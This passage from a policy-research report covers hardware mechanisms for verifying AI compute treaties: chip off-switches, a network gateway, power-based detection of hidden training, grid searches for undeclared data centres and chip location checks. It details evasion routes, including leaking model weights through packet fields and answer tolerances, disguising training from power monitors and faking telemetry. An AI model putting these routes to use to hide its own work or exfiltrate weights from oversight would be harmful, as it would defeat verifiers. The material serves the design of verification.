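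Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for reporting, because someone who cheats in secret does not want an inspector to find a broken seal. Blocking is also meant to restrain a government that has openly left the treaty and no longer cares whether inspectors find tampering, so it requires a tamper-proof enclosure. Such an enclosure might blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip before the attacker can get past the controls. The 2024 memo required tamper-proof enclosures for every device, while the 2025 study treats tamper-evident ones as sufficient for verification.

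Errors are also more expensive with blocking. If an H100's enclosure mistakenly destroyed its chip once every hundred years on average, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth about $30 million. A wrongly triggered compute limit could stop a whole training run. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that developers would accept an added cost of 1 to 2 per cent typically, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly support the system.

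Reporting and blocking devices also need different ways of updating their rules. A reporting device identifies which version of the rules it checked, so the owner can install updates voluntarily and the verifier can reject certificates based on an old version. A blocking device has to force the owner to update. Its operating licence would specify a minimum version, and the guarantee processor would halt the chip if the owner had not installed that version before the old licence expired. If licences lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

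### Thousands of off-switches inside one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switches would move the blocking function into the AI chip's own circuits. Each of thousands of security blocks would control a small but essential task, such as sending data left or right according to their address. A block works as follows:

1. It generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The owner forwards this number to the regulator, who signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
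3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is fixed in its circuits. It holds no secret that an attacker could extract.
4. A valid licence increases the block's allowance, and every operation reduces it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task. It also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power.

The signature check needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks of that size have 400 million transistors, which matches his figure of 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors.

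Two of Petrie's other figures appear to assume fewer blocks. He multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips and two licences a day for five years, and gets 36 × 10^12 licences. The correct product is 3.65 × 10^12, and his total would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The chance that a new random number matches an old one is negligible either way. His estimate that a chip would send about 10 kB of random numbers for each renewal also fits roughly 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks of 16 bytes each, the chip would send 160 kB.

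This matters because the numbers have to leave the data centre. Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated sites may fear a leak, and the larger figure makes that fear more reasonable. A hidden function in the chips could replace the random numbers with encrypted pieces of the model, which look just as random. A cluster of 100,000 chips would send out 16 GB at each renewal, so daily renewals could leak a 2-terabyte model in 125 days. One of Petrie's alternative designs would avoid this by building each number from the block's identity and a counter, so that the owner could predict every number and confirm that it carried nothing else.

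The off-switches measure how much work a chip does but not what the work is for, so they cannot enforce a limit on a single model. Petrie suggests that later versions could accept licences for particular weights or approved programs. His main concern is a well-funded criminal or commercial project to unlock at least 10,000 stolen chips, though he also considers attacks by states.

Ansari compares three ways to meter a chip's work. Petrie's blocks force an attacker to defeat thousands of circuits, but they are spread across the whole chip with no common enclosure. A guarantee processor is easier to enclose but is a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in an H100, but these are meant for finding software faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari recommends the existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate,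 and enclosed guarantee processors for treaties.

### Development times and funding

Published estimates of how soon such hardware could be ready vary with the design:

| Source | Design | Estimate or rating |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Hardened security module in new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years for wide deployment |
| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG built into new chips | 1 to 4 years to change the designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips |
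| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG through added parts or new firmware | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy |
| Barnett and colleagues at MIRI | On-chip mechanisms in general | Low technological readiness |
| Ansari | On-chip metering and off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Ansari | Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The CNAS estimate totals 5.5 to 8 years, and Petrie and Aarne's totals 3.7 to 7.9. Aarne worked on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the leading manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones in frontier development between late 2030 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the data centres of the late 2020s would include the devices, but that is no longer realistic for hardware built into new chips.

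Ansari's April 2026 survey covers 20 mechanisms, of which seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Governments can already use some of them, including cloud companies' billing records, physical inspections and export controls. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering, proof of training and off-switches, all require more research. Ansari based his ratings on published work, so they would not reflect unpublished progress at a chip company or a government laboratory. When sources disagreed, he chose the more cautious rating.

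Most of the known funding for FlexHEG research has come from philanthropy. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* invited further projects. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version. The four projects in their plan would take a total of about 50 to 90 person-years, mostly for the guarantee processor and the software that records and checks a chip's operations.

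Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete FlexHEG device as of late 2026. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside, and a few companies are working on enclosures. Neither would show whether a guarantee processor can keep up with a frontier training run, which is the question that most needs an experiment.

### Who would control the rules

A government that can stop AI chips by withholding licences can stop the chips in a rival's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, and expects many states to reject a system that gives one authority so much power. Criminals could also steal the signing keys and issue unlimited licences, or destroy the keys, which would eventually stop every chip. Petrie suggests keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for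 different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign.

Multi-party approval reduces the power of any single government, but its effect depends on how many signatures are required. If a change needs k signatures out of n, any k parties can impose it and any n − k + 1 can block it. In a group of five with a threshold of three, three governments can tighten the rules for the other two. If all five must sign, nobody can impose a rule on anyone else. But if licence renewals also need all five signatures, one government can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different decisions, so a treaty could require many signatures for a new restriction and few for a routine renewal.

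Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also propose keeping the current rules in force for longer when the parties disagree, and adding a baseline set of rules that nobody can revoke. They compare this baseline to a bill of rights. It might guarantee, for example, that every chip keeps part of its normal speed. They admit that the level is difficult to choose, because a generous baseline would leave enough computing power to break the treaty and a very low one would protect nobody.

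The baseline also helps prevent the rules from gradually expanding. An update can change who approves later updates, so a system that begins with a limit on the largest training runs could end up controlling what smaller models may do. Only limits fixed in the device can rule this out. However, the treaty parties could not then repair a security flaw in the fixed part without the owners' cooperation, and would lose some of the flexibility that the 2024 memo called essential.

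*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that governments could use such devices for surveillance. Aarne, Fist and Withers argue that the mechanisms need no secret monitoring and should apply primarily to data-centre chips. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so almost no one's own computer would be affected. But people's conversations with AI models run on these chips, so the narrow scope alone does not protect their privacy. That would depend on what the guarantee processor can send out and whether independent experts can inspect its software.

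Small organisations could get lighter rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests, for example, requiring only that their clusters stay below a maximum size. A developer could still combine exempt clusters, as in Rahman's simulation. A device that no longer required licences but still attached compute logs to exported data would reduce this risk without letting anyone switch off a university's chips.

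Rival states would also have to agree on who makes the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two blocs could supply one, with the device locking down if their outputs differed. A hidden function would then work only if both processors contained it. They expect this to raise the added cost from perhaps 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's price. But the arrangement protects secrets better than it protects access to the chips, because either bloc could still disable the device by making its own processor produce a different output.

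Reporting without blocking avoids the objections about remote disablement, because no outsider can stop a chip that needs no licence. It would not restrain a government that had decided to break the treaty openly, but the other parties would learn that the certificates had stopped. This is probably the better option for a first agreement between rivals, because each side accepts scrutiny without letting the other disable its chips. A device that only reports also does not need to control the AI chip, so it could sit outside the server and collect its evidence from the cables.

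## Monitoring from outside the chip with network taps and power sensors

Weight snapshots, attestation and guarantee processors all rely on hardware inside the server. If the chip's maker has hidden a backdoor in it, or its owner has extracted its key, the evidence may be false. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that a verifier can collect without trusting the AI chip. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could collect it, network taps, which copy or hash the data passing along a cable, and analogue sensors, which measure a physical quantity such as the current in a power cable.

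Operators can add network taps and power sensors to existing data centres, even those full of insecure chips, and engineers can design these small, separate devices primarily for security. But the devices give only indirect evidence. They record the data entering and leaving a machine, or how much electricity it uses, and someone must then infer what the machine was doing.

### The Secure Gateway Device

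A prover gains little from a hidden training run if they cannot get the results out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues based their June 2026 design for a Secure Gateway Device on this idea. The cluster would connect to the outside world only through such devices. The verifier would receive a hash of everything that passed through, while the prover would keep the data and have to produce it on request.

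Hashing the contents is not enough, because a prover could hide messages elsewhere in the traffic. Networks send data in small packets, each with a header that holds addresses and other technical details. Some header fields can take almost any value, and the timing of the packets can also carry a signal. The device handles traffic as follows:

1. The prover and the verifier each supply a random number generator. Each generator commits to a number before it receives the other's, and the device then combines the two bit by bit. If one number is 1011 and the other is 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever they differ. The result is random as long as either side chose at random, so neither can plant a message in it.
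2. A component called the active warden overwrites the free header fields with these numbers and sets any padding to zero. A fixed public rule could fill the fields instead, but outsiders could then predict the values and hijack connections.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most signals hidden in their timing.
4. A hash processor hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
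5. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else went out.
6. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to a trusted cluster for replay.

This design has no processor that both sides must trust. The verifier relies on the hash processor, but the prover does not have to, because it can check every hash. The prover controls another component that evens out the timing of the hashes, and the verifier can compare the hashes that enter and leave it. Both sides can check that the warden used the agreed random numbers. The splitters are passive optical parts with no program to corrupt, and one-way optical isolators let each side observe the other's messages without altering them.

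Random challenges keep the checking affordable. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, the chance that 3,200 challenges include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^3200 ≈ 0.96

The number of challenges needed does not depend on how much data the cluster sends, but 0.1 per cent of a large cluster's records is still a lot. In one of Cankaya and colleagues' examples, 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If every response were 8,000 tokens long, the cluster would send about 4.3 billion responses a day, and 4.3 million of them could be false. To have the same chance of catching a prover who falsified one record in 100,000, the verifier would need about 320,000 challenges.

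The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. Because replays are inexact, the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a prover could use that tolerance to encode about 0.1 bits per token. For the same 200,000 GPUs, this comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make answers exactly repeatable, which already works when the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests are all the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that does this for a large commercial model. A prover could also signal by faking hardware failures, but at normal failure rates this would send only about 1,250 bits a day, which is enough for four encryption keys but far too little for a model.

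The device makes it harder to export results, but does not by itself prevent hidden work. A prover could train a forbidden model inside the cluster, use it there and send out only a short answer. The design also does not limit hidden incoming messages. Further taps on the cables between the chips would record the traffic of the training run. Baker and colleagues list analyzing this traffic as an open problem, because a verifier would have to use it to show that the cluster ran only the declared work. Someone would also have to guard the building against data leaving by other routes, such as radio signals and signals sent along the power lines.

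Cankaya and colleagues have published a design specification, not a working device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built wardens that reach 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya's team expects a demonstration to cost about as much as paying a few engineers for a few months.

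### Recognising training from a chip's electricity use

Power measurements could expose the hidden work itself. When a model answers users, it only runs forwards, from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token. Training also updates the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's power use briefly dips.

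Three studies from 2026 tried to recognise training from such differences. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the readings a GPU reports about itself, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into categories, on examples of training, inference and other computing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also trained a classifier on labelled examples, but they measured the current with a probe clamped around the GPU's power cables. This current is a side channel, a physical trace that a computation leaves by accident.

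The third study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but gave the program no examples of training. The verifier records the declared work and the program flags anything that looks different, so the verifier doesn't have to predict how a prover might disguise a forbidden run.

| | Telemetry | Probe and labelled examples | Probe and declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
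| Source | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* |
| Hardware | Nine types of Nvidia GPU | One Nvidia H200 | One Nvidia H200 |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | About 200,000 |
| Data | 1,404 runs | 1,610 recordings of 5 seconds | 23.4 hours |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier | At least 99.9% of training detected |
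| False alarms | 3.06% of work that was not training | About 3% of recordings misclassified, in any direction | One in 8.8 hours |
| Detection of the hardest disguises | 43 to 87% | 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 99.9% |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable because some tests were harder than others. In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari disguised training in new ways and then improved the classifier. Their lowest figures are for disguises that were new to the classifier and devised by an evader who could study how an earlier version worked. The disguises in the supply-current study were not adapted to the detector. They also did not include the type that caused the most trouble in the other two studies, which spreads small updates thinly among permitted work.

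Gargiulo and Kulp improved detection of that type with a rule that searches for the dip in power during an update. The rule caused no false alarms on the recordings they used to set it, but caused some on recordings they had held back. The four disguises they tested also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so the same run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several GPUs together, which is encouraging because every frontier run uses several GPUs together.

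### False alarms and false recordings

A false-alarm rate that is harmless on one chip is a problem in a large data centre. If 100,000 GPUs were running only permitted inference, telemetry with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent would wrongly flag about 3,060 of them at any time. The probes, with one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run occupies thousands of chips at once, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many connected chips raise one together. None of the three studies tested such a rule at the scale of a data centre.

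A model was generating answers for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours, and the GPU was idle for the rest. The monitor raised no alarms while the model was answering, but that period was too short to rule out a true rate as high as six alarms an hour.

However, the monitor was fast. The researcher hid 188 short episodes of training among inference, some only about five seconds long, and the monitor detected every one, with a typical delay of three seconds.

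The monitor's weakness is that it depends on a recording of declared work. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor can raise obvious false alarms. When the recordings left out idle periods, it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A corrupted recording is more dangerous, because if the prover secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. The verifier therefore has to watch the recording being made, repeat it on several days, and later run some known training to check that the monitor responds. A chip that runs many models for changing numbers of users would also need far more recordings than the one small model in this study, which had 168 million weights.

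Telemetry is the easiest of the three to collect, because every recent Nvidia GPU already produces the readings. But Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the readings pass through software the prover controls, so the prover could invent them or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and assume that the chip has protected counters, signs its readings and runs a monitoring program that nobody can replace. The verifier must then trust the chip again. Telemetry is better suited to a cloud company that wants to know what its customers are doing, since the company controls the machines.

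### What a power trace reveals

A probe good enough to recognise training may also pick up secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model became active. A verifier who kept detailed recordings of every chip might therefore be able to steal some of the secrets the inspection was meant to protect.

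One safeguard is an information barrier, like those developed for inspecting warheads, that releases only an alarm. Another is to measure less often. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their data to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from about 97 to 95 per cent, so a verifier needs far fewer than ten million a second. Rahman and Tajdari take one reading a second, and their readings contain no weights, data or code. But months of such readings would probably show when a developer trained its models and how many chips it used, which a competitor would like to know.

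### One meter for a whole data centre

A meter on a building's main power supply would reveal much less about any one chip, but a verifier would need only one or a few. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether such a meter could still detect training. In a large run, thousands of chips calculate together and pause about once a second to exchange results. The building's power use therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm, whereas inference produces irregular changes. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the team used a tracking method from sonar that can follow a changing tone.

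In simulated data, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Checking every five-minute period at that false-alarm rate would produce almost three false alarms a day, so the team also combined the results over time to keep the rate near 0.1 per cent for a whole day.

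They then simulated eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only large variations in the amount of work per training step often defeated the tracker. The most effective version hid 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In small experiments, the variations that worked best increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent.

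A prover could instead use batteries to smooth the building's power use, which some operators may do anyway to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also cause false alarms. The simulation is based on published descriptions of data centres because detailed measurements from real ones are trade secrets. A trial in a working data centre is the obvious next step.

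This method would suit a rule that reserves certain data centres for inference. It would be much less useful where some training is allowed, because the rhythm does not show whether a training run is permitted.

### Adding up the computation

Where training is allowed, a verifier could try compute accounting. The prover declares all its work, the verifier estimates how much electricity that work should take, and any electricity use above the estimate suggests hidden work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assumed a perfect meter and took measurements on Nvidia A100 GPUs to calculate how much work a prover could still hide.

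The difficulty is that one operation does not always take the same amount of energy. Across all the number formats and data they tried, the figure ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Even for 16-bit numbers alone it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19. A prover could do its declared work at the low end of this range and spend the energy it saved on something else. The hidden work, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, can be at most the smaller of these two limits:

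- Energy: h × (r₁ − r₀)/r₂ + b
- Time: 2 × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r₂ is the lowest energy per hidden operation, 0.51 picojoules. The term b, about 0.26, allows for uncertainty about the power the chip uses apart from its calculations. The factor of 2 allows for hidden work that uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. When h is 0.42, the energy limit is 0.42 × 1.09/0.51 + 0.26, or 1.16, and the time limit is also 1.16. This is the worst case for the verifier, who could not rule out hidden work larger than everything the machine could have declared.

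That figure is a cautious upper bound, because a prover may not be able to achieve all the favourable conditions at once. In an actual test, the team hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. Extra knowledge or assumptions reduce the bound:

| What the verifier adds to the meter | Most that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| A check of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Replay of the declared work, at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
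| The assumption that hidden work takes as much energy per operation as a real language model | 0.071 |
| The assumption that the chip is never in its lowest-power idle state | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because running a chip more slowly can reduce the energy it uses per operation. If the speed is unknown, replay leaves the bound at about 1. There is not yet a ready, trusted way to read the speed from outside, though an antenna beside the machine might work.

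Nobody has extended the calculation to a whole data centre. If the lowest figure applied to 100,000 H100s, a prover could hide the work of 5,900 of them. At full speed, those chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, more than the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Power measurements alone are therefore too imprecise to enforce a compute limit of that size at a large site.

### Hashes and power readings compared

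The two kinds of outside evidence differ in what they establish and in what they cost the prover:

| | Hashes of network traffic | Power measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Exact for the data that passed through, but no direct evidence of work inside | Evidence of work inside, but only a probable type or a rough amount |
| Secrets exposed | Little more than the volume of traffic, until a trusted cluster examines the data | Little from a slow building meter, possibly model details from a fast probe on each chip |
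| Installation | A gateway on every outside link, storage for all the data, and a building with no other exits | One or a few meters for a building, or a probe for every GPU |

A building meter is the easiest device to install first, and the one a prover would have the least reason to refuse. The gateway is much more burdensome, because the prover must reroute all the data centre's traffic and store the contents, including customers' conversations. But the two work better together, because the gateway's records could give the verifier declared work to replay, which compute accounting needs, and the meter covers hidden work whose results never leave the building.

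### Finding undeclared sites from grid data

Neither device helps if the verifier doesn't know that a data centre exists. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity companies could find such sites in the United States. Parshall starts with a site of 16 H100s, the same size as in Rahman's simulation of scattered training. With cooling, it would use about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes, so it could not be mistaken for an ordinary household.

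A site with its own meter would be easy to pick out among businesses as well. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, and most of those use much less at night, while AI chips run around the clock. In one sample of buildings that average at least 50 kilowatts, fewer than 1 per cent had such a steady load, and inspectors could visit those.

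It is harder to find chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host would have to use at least five times as much electricity as the chips, or the increase would be noticeable. About 235,000 American sites use enough to hide 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random, and the number depends on the size of the training run:

| Training run | Hidden sites needed to finish in two years | Inspections a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
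|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more sites. The number of inspections needed also depends on how efficient scattered training is. Rahman's simulation needed 34 sites for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and with that many, about 9,900 inspections a year would be enough. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year. The inspection estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

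Electricity companies already do similar work. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at around 4,000 sites, each using about as much electricity as 16 H100s. The utility BC Hydro compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent. But such searches can intrude on privacy. Sacramento's utility gave the police lists of customers with high consumption, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice.

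For bigger sites, the main difficulty is telling AI from other heavy users of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an electricity company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but the load could also come from an ordinary data centre or a cryptocurrency mine, of which the United States has at least 137. A load of 1 megawatt could be a large hospital or a cold store.

They also warn that an operator can avoid the grid by generating its own power, a case that Parshall leaves for later work. His method also assumes that the inspectors can trust the grid data. This is reasonable for a government looking for illegal data centres in its own country. Under a treaty between rivals, a state that wanted to hide a data centre could also falsify its electricity records, so the verifier would need its own meters on that state's grid or another way to find the chips.

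## Location checks in the Chip Security Act and the dispute over Nvidia's H20

If a chip could show roughly where it is, a verifier could detect when it has left its declared data centre. Location checks are the form of chip-based verification closest to becoming law. In December 2026 the US Congress was preparing to vote on a defence bill containing the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of American AI chips to guard against the chips' diversion to countries such as China. China objects to these checks, so the dispute bears on whether a tool that one state imposes on another could later help verify an agreement between them.

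### Measuring distance by delay

The most promising method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the answer arrives, and checks the signature to confirm which chip replied.
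4. It calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. If a server receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the two signals have travelled at most 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there from Malaysia would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore show that the chip was not in Shenzhen.

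In practice the bound is larger than the true distance, because cables rarely run straight, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the delay caused by busy networks. It could also subtract the signing time, but only if it knew that nobody could sign faster. A cheat might send the signal by radio for part of the way, at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would take a 10-millisecond reply to mean that the chip is within 1,500 km.

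That is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to show which side of a nearby border a server is on. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a server there would have to reply in under two milliseconds to rule out a move across the border. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best accuracy of about 20 miles (32 km) from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

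The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that timing a chip's replies is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake. GPS signals are too weak to reach into data centres. The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the signing key is nearby. A slow or missing reply proves very little, because the chip might be in China, switched off or broken.

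Even a quick reply shows only where the key is, so an owner who extracted it could leave it on an ordinary computer in Malaysia and send the chip to China. The reply also does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

The method protects secrets well. The server can determine the chip's identity, its rough position and that it was running, but nothing about the model or the data. A prover that had already declared its data centres would reveal almost nothing new.

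### How many chips smugglers move

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers still brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100, together they could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 30 days at full speed, roughly 18 times the estimated training compute of GPT-5. The estimate is very uncertain because the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered establish only a minimum, and researchers have to model the rest.

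Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors had accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Erich Grunewald of IAPS said in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a shell company usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

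Nvidia long played down chip smuggling. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares two statements by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed smuggling was taking place.

### The Chip Security Act from 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight lawmakers followed with a House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would have required chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" within 180 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined this term to cover almost any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure.

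Later versions spelled out the options and gave companies more time. An amendment of August 2025, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), extended the deadline to one year. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42 to 0. In June Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a further version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department choose among four kinds of mechanism:

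- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company that keeps secure control of them or by another body the department considers reliable (these are statements by organisations, unlike the signed reports that chips produce);
- the delay method, with trusted landmark servers and secure software or firmware;
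- any other mechanism that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so an exporter might never have to use the delay method. The requirement would apply only to AI chips for data centres, and only after export, so chips inside the United States would be exempt. The destinations of concern are countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and any others the department adds.

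The June text sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | If the Act became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the planned mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rules and requirement for exported chips | 1 year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if the department wants one | 2 years after that assessment | December 2030 |

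The June version also gave the department more discretion than the committee's. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which required secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable" and a rule making companies report failed checks. The June text required mechanisms only as far as the department's own report recommended them, and it made the reporting rule optional. The department could also waive any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, if foreign chips outside the rules were plentiful and its other powers had not solved the problem.

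Rehman, who has no legal training, raises another objection that is easy to check against the bill's text. The bill would require only periodic audits, so an owner who knew the date could borrow chips or move them before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by making some visits at short notice. The Commerce Department could do the same, but the bill would not require it to.

Enforcement would be cheap for the government. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would need ten more employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. At the estimated rate, 450,000 missing chips would mean about 600 new cases a day, too many for ten people to follow up one by one. But if many of the chips travelled in shipments of thousands, the alerts would arrive in clusters, and a small staff could start with the largest.

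The Act was close to passage by early December. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed on 3 December to attach three export control bills to the defence bill. His was the last approval needed. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text, more than 4,000 pages long, on 8 December, and that the House could vote that week. They credit the momentum partly to revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for smuggling. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

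AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that the Chip Security Act is one of three acts added to the House defence bill. As of 9 December, both chambers still had to approve the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, although negotiators may have changed the June terms.

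### CSET's assessment of the methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network mapping and the delay method. To be useful, a check had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and the delay method met all four criteria.

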